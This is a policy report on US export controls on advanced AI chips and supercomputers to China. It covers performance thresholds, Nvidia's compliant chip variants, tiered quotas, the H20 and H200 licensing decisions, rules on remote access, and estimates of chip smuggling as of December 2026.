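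China has only partly returned to the TOP500 list. TOP500 (2026) kept LineShine in first place in November and noted that China had reported no other big system. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) counted 18 Chinese machines on the November list and 163 American ones. OceanLight and Tianhe-3 are still not listed more than five years after their first Linpack runs, though their reported speeds would have placed both among the five fastest.

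## Performance thresholds for AI chips since 2022

Listing supercomputing centers by name restricted only the buyers that officials had identified. This limitation mattered more with artificial intelligence (AI), because any company with enough of the right chips could train an advanced model, and most Chinese companies were not on the list. In 2003 the United States had lifted controls on most general-purpose microprocessors. On 7 October 2022 it restored performance thresholds for individual chips and added an end-use rule for the supercomputers that buyers might build from them.

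The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) justified the controls by arguing that China could use AI models trained on such chips to improve weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. It also cited the older concern about exascale supercomputing.

### The 2022 limits and the chips that fitted under them

The 2022 rule required a license to export a chip to China if the chip met two limits. The first was a score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handled. The second was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992, and had a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Officials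 set the limits at or just below the figures of a product they wanted to stop, whereas in 1999 they had set a limit just above the performance of an Intel server to release it from control.

Nvidia only had to stay below one of the limits. It kept the A100's processing speed, cut its link speed to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It then made the H800, a version of the faster H100 with the same cut. Officials reasoned that training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links would limit a cluster's performance.

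The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model on 2,048 H800s despite the chips' slower links, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek's engineers reserved part of each chip for communication and scheduled data transfers to overlap with calculation. These workarounds used some computing power and took a lot of engineering effort.

### TPP and performance density

In October 2023 the government dropped the link speed from the test, and the new limits took effect on 17 November. They use total processing performance (TPP):

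$$TPP = 2 \times M \times b$$

$M$ is the chip's peak rate in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second, and $b$ is the bit length. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. It counts as two operations, so the formula includes a factor of 2. The exporter uses whichever bit length gives the highest result.

Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. The chip is half as fast with 16-bit numbers, but the TPP is the same because the bit length doubles. Nvidia also advertises a rate twice as high for data with many zeros, which does not count toward TPP under the rule.

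The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The H100 covers 814, so its density is about 19.4. The strictest category covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second category covers somewhat weaker data-center chips:

- TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
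- TPP of at least 1,600, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

The density limit stops a manufacturer from dividing a powerful chip into small ones for the buyer to recombine. If Nvidia cut an H100 into four equal pieces, each would have a TPP of 3,958 but the same density as the whole chip, and would still need a license. The company would have to cut it into ten to bring each piece under 1,600. Joining that many pieces would bring back the communication problem that the link-speed limit was meant to exploit.

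| Nvidia chip | Link speed (GB per second) | TPP | Performance density | Memory speed (TB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 900 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 400 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 900 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4.8 |

The 2023 limits covered the A800 and H800. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 and performance density were just below the thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2. It had 15 percent of the H100's TPP but faster memory. When a chip runs a finished model, it reads much of the model from memory for each new piece of text, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20 was poor for training but could outperform the H100 at some of this work. TPP did not account for memory, an omission that auditors had criticized in MTOPS in 2000.

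In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on certain high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. This hindered Chinese companies trying to build their own AI chips, but Nvidia could still sell its H20 chip with the memory already attached.

The 2023 limits also covered a gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, with a TPP of about 5,285. The government gave chips not meant for data centers an exception similar to the advance notices of 1998. *AI Diffusion Rule*, the 2025 text from the Bureau of Industry and Security, requires exporters to notify the bureau at least 25 days before shipping. They must include the chip's TPP, density and memory speed. If the chips are for a cluster, they must also give the cluster's total TPP and state whether outside companies will use it.

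### A supercomputer defined by the space it fills

The 2022 rule defined a supercomputer as a system with a peak of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet. That volume equals 6,400 square feet of floor covered with racks six and a half feet high. An exporter needs a license for chips and computers that it knows will go into such a machine in China. In 2023 the bureau extended this requirement to Macau and the other countries under an American arms embargo.

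The definition closes the gap that clusters had opened because it counts all computers inside the volume, even those joined by an ordinary commercial network. About 1,500 H100s reach 100 petaflops and would fill only a fraction of that volume.

The rule can also cover chips that would not otherwise need a license. Nvidia rates the H20 at 44 teraflops of 32-bit arithmetic, so about 4,550 of them in one hall would count as a supercomputer. An exporter that knew of such a plan would need a license for those chips, although it could sell them without one for smaller installations.

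The volume limit keeps the definition from treating all the computers on a large campus as one machine. It also lets an owner avoid the definition by spreading the racks through a bigger building. Signals in optical fiber take about half a microsecond to cover 100 meters, so this would slow most work only slightly. As in 1996, the exporter's duty depends on what it knows about the buyer's plans.

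### Tiers and quotas

The threshold still did not limit how many chips a country could have. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world's countries into tiers. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries could buy chips almost freely for use in those countries. China and other embargoed countries still faced a presumption of denial. The remaining countries, which made up most of the world, got quotas measured in TPP.

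A buyer in a middle country could receive 26.9 million TPP a year without an individual license, equal to about 1,700 H100s. Larger orders counted against a national allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Data-center operators that met security standards could qualify for much more. Buyers in allied countries had to promise not to rent the chips to companies based elsewhere for training the most powerful closed models.

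A quota on total TPP also limits how much computing power a buyer can accumulate, whereas the 1996 tiers limited only the speed of each machine. However, enforcing the quota requires counting every shipment, and smuggled shipments go unreported.

The system was never tested in practice. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, according to JD Supra (2025), and that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, the announcement followed protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The government did not formally withdraw the rule until November 2026.

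The long interval caused confusion about which older requirements still applied. The law-firm analysis *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the bureau settled one question on 31 May 2026 by confirming that overseas subsidiaries of companies based in China still needed licenses, as they had since November 2023.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

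In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. The requirement covered any chip that matched the H20's memory or link speed, so the controls now included features that TPP does not measure. In July officials reversed themselves and promised licenses. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

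In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips. To qualify, a chip needed a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6.5 terabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B200 did not qualify because its TPP is about 36,000.

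The conditions published in the Federal Register limited a company's shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what it shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter also had to show that the sales would not take factory capacity from American customers, and the buyer had to screen remote users. These conditions concern supply as much as security, and the 1990s licenses had no comparable volume cap. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the chips traveled through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff.

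Few chips reached China at first. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Reluctance in Washington does not seem to explain this, since Kessler had pressed the staff to approve sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

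Beijing was also restricting the trade. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that China had approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company reportedly had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. In the 1990s Vijay Bhatkar had wanted to keep Cray out of India to protect the Param. Unlike him, China's government could impose such a policy, even while its companies used the American chips abroad.

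On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company would stop selling the H200 in China. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that the government had not forbidden the sales. Jensen Huang, who had helped negotiate the arrangement with Trump, had resigned as chief executive the week before. Occhino's *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him* (2026) reports that the board reinstated him on 23 November. Nvidia still does not appear to have resumed the sales.

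### The rules in December 2026

The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It and the earlier rules still in force make up the current system, in which "controlled chips" are those that reach the 2023 limits and "embargoed countries" are Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China.

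| Transaction | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Controlled chips to an embargoed country | License; case-by-case review for chips of the H200's class going to China or Macau, presumption of denial for faster ones |
| Controlled chips to a company based in an embargoed country, wherever it operates | License |
| Controlled chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | License, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is based in the United States and the required reports are filed |
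| Chips and computers for a supercomputer in an embargoed country | License, if the exporter knows of the use |
| Controlled chips for a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in embargoed countries | License, reviewed case by case |

The government chose the five countries in the third row because it saw a high risk that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes that Washington may use import restrictions or listings against countries that tolerate evasion.

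The government has also moved some of the checking to chip factories. Since January 2025, a foreign factory making an advanced logic chip has had to presume that the chip is a controlled data-center chip unless the designer has approval or the factory can show otherwise. In April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) extended designers' application deadline to 31 December. The November rule then left designers in countries where controlled chips need a license with fewer ways to overcome the presumption.

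The measure in the last row of the table changed the law most. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau issued an opinion in January 2009 that export rules did not cover the sale of computing time over a network. It repeated this in 2014. The older rules governed the movement of hardware, and renting a chip does not move it, so a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could generally rent thousands of them in Malaysia.

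Much renting remains legal. A data center can provide Chinese companies with up to 12 million TPP, equal to about 760 H100s, without a license. A customer could rent a similar amount from each of several unconnected operators, although it would struggle to train one large model across them. The rule also exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those online stores use to suggest products. Data centers that were already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a license, so some may lawfully continue until mid-February 2027.

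The rule concerns data centers outside the United States. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 4 December 2026) points out that Chinese companies may still build data centers inside the United States and use them from abroad. A bill to extend export controls to remote access in general has passed the House but not the Senate, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Other Senate bills would let Congress review licenses for advanced AI chips and have the Commerce Department track the chips after export.

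### How closely the 1990s resemble the present

By the tests in *Building on the Basics*, an AI server should be hard to control. Nvidia ships millions of data-center chips, whereas computer makers in 1995 expected to lose track of a model at a few thousand units. A server with eight top chips costs around $400,000, close to the price of the Silicon Graphics Challenge, the study's difficult middle case. The AI server needs more power and cooling than a Challenge did, but a truck can carry several.

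The weapons program in William Reinsch's 1998 argument needed only five or ten computers, but a company training a leading AI model needs tens of thousands of chips. A smuggler who delivers fifty servers has evaded the rule but has given the buyer only 400 chips. Regulators can therefore lose track of many chips and still restrict the total. This advantage is smaller for uses that need few chips, such as running a finished model for a military unit.

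The AI chip controls should last when the 1990s server controls did not because what is needed to make the restricted products is now harder to obtain. American companies dominated the market in both periods, so a shortage of foreign competitors cannot explain the difference. In the 1990s the United States restricted servers but let civilian buyers in China and Russia import most of the processors and parts for them. Today one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the leading AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. The United States and its allies restrict those machines too. Their controls are not identical, however, and one of the Senate bills would press the Netherlands and Japan to match the American ones.

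Slow interconnects limit computing power less than they seemed to in 2000, when they made clusters unsuitable for some kinds of work. Training an AI model also requires heavy communication between chips, but the chips do a lot of arithmetic for each number they exchange. DeepSeek's work on the H800 suggests that skilled programmers can hide much of the communication delay.

The government has revised the rules at least as often as it did in the 1990s, but mostly to tighten them. Every change between 1994 and 2002 raised the limit. Most of the recent revisions closed gaps that sellers had found, and the main limit for AI chips was still 4,800 in December 2026, although Nvidia's best products had passed seven times that figure. The main exception was the H200 decision, which left the limit in place but changed how officials treated license applications for chips above it. For a licensed buyer,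 this has much the same effect as a higher limit.

Delaying new controls now helps buyers, whereas the six-month wait that Congress imposed in 1997 held back the release of faster computers. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that longer notice helps companies comply, and it gave 30 days for most of its new provisions. But it defended acting faster in October 2022, saying that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts. The sudden changes have a drawback, since companies complained that the 2022 rule was so complex that only a few specialists could follow it.

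### Diversion and the size of the gap

Diversion still resembles the case of the Sun computer that ended up in Changsha, but on a far larger scale. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provided computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect it of passing Nvidia chips to China. Singapore has investigated whether servers declared for Malaysia were sent elsewhere, and Malaysia has opened its own inquiry. Huang resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

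At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, members of both parties questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang about smuggling (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). He conceded that people had probably smuggled the company's chips (Associated Press, *Jensen Huang concedes that computers with Nvidia's chips have been improperly diverted*, 2026).

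The government may have been slow as well. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, the same reason given for holding back new names from the Entity List. According to the BIS press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote-access rule, which is unusual for a Commerce regulation.

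Estimates of how many restricted chips have reached China vary widely. Grunewald and Fist, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled there in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Nanos and colleagues, writing for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. At 1.4 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and cooling, that would be roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million chips.

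Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times as much as Taiwan reports sending. Taiwan records the first destination and China records where the goods were made, so a Taiwanese server shipped through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. The category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but the shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests AI servers.

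They value this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would buy about 220,000 chips, which would use well under the estimated 1.5 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate depends on SemiAnalysis's private data and on other routes, including re-exports from the United States, which the firm believes are the largest source. The trade figures are good evidence of large-scale diversion but weaker evidence for the full estimate.

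China still appears to be well behind the United States. In a 2025 count by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, it had about a fifth as much documented AI supercomputer performance as the United States. Smuggled chips may be missing from that count, since their owners have reason to hide them, so the real gap could be smaller.

### Whether the thresholds will erode again

Huang, the most prominent critic of the controls, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". His argument is close to the one computer makers used in the 1990s, that refusing sales hands customers to competitors. James reported that Chinese chips had cornered the home market before the H200 arrived, which gives the argument some support. But Beijing was limiting imports, so the report does not show that Chinese buyers preferred domestic chips.

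A second reason to expect erosion is that the computing power needed for a given task falls over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how, as hardware and algorithms improve, more developers can afford a given level of AI capability, including a dangerous one. *Building on the Basics* had found the same pattern in weapons design. A threshold that keeps a capability out of reach in 2026 may not do so a few years later, even without smuggling.

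Pilz, Heim and Brown also argue that the same improvements help the developers with the most computing power, who are usually the first to reach new capabilities. An export control can therefore preserve a country's lead even if it doesn't keep rivals from reaching a particular capability, though the benefit depends on how the leading country uses the extra time.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) gives the main reasons for thinking that AI hardware is easier to govern: large installations are detectable, sellers can exclude buyers, officials can count chips, and very few companies can produce the best ones. Diversion on the scale that SemiAnalysis describes weakens the second and third reasons. It weakens the fourth less, because smuggling chips that TSMC has already made does not give China the ability to make its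 own.

The 1990s thresholds failed mainly because Western companies sold ever faster processors to everyone. Gaming cards could put the same pressure on the 4,800 limit, which the RTX 4090 passed in 2022, though officials can keep exempting chips that are not meant for data centers. For chips that train the largest models, the outcome depends more on whether Chinese factories can make competitive versions in large numbers without the restricted chipmaking machines. LineShine does not show whether they can, because its designers have not disclosed who made its processors.
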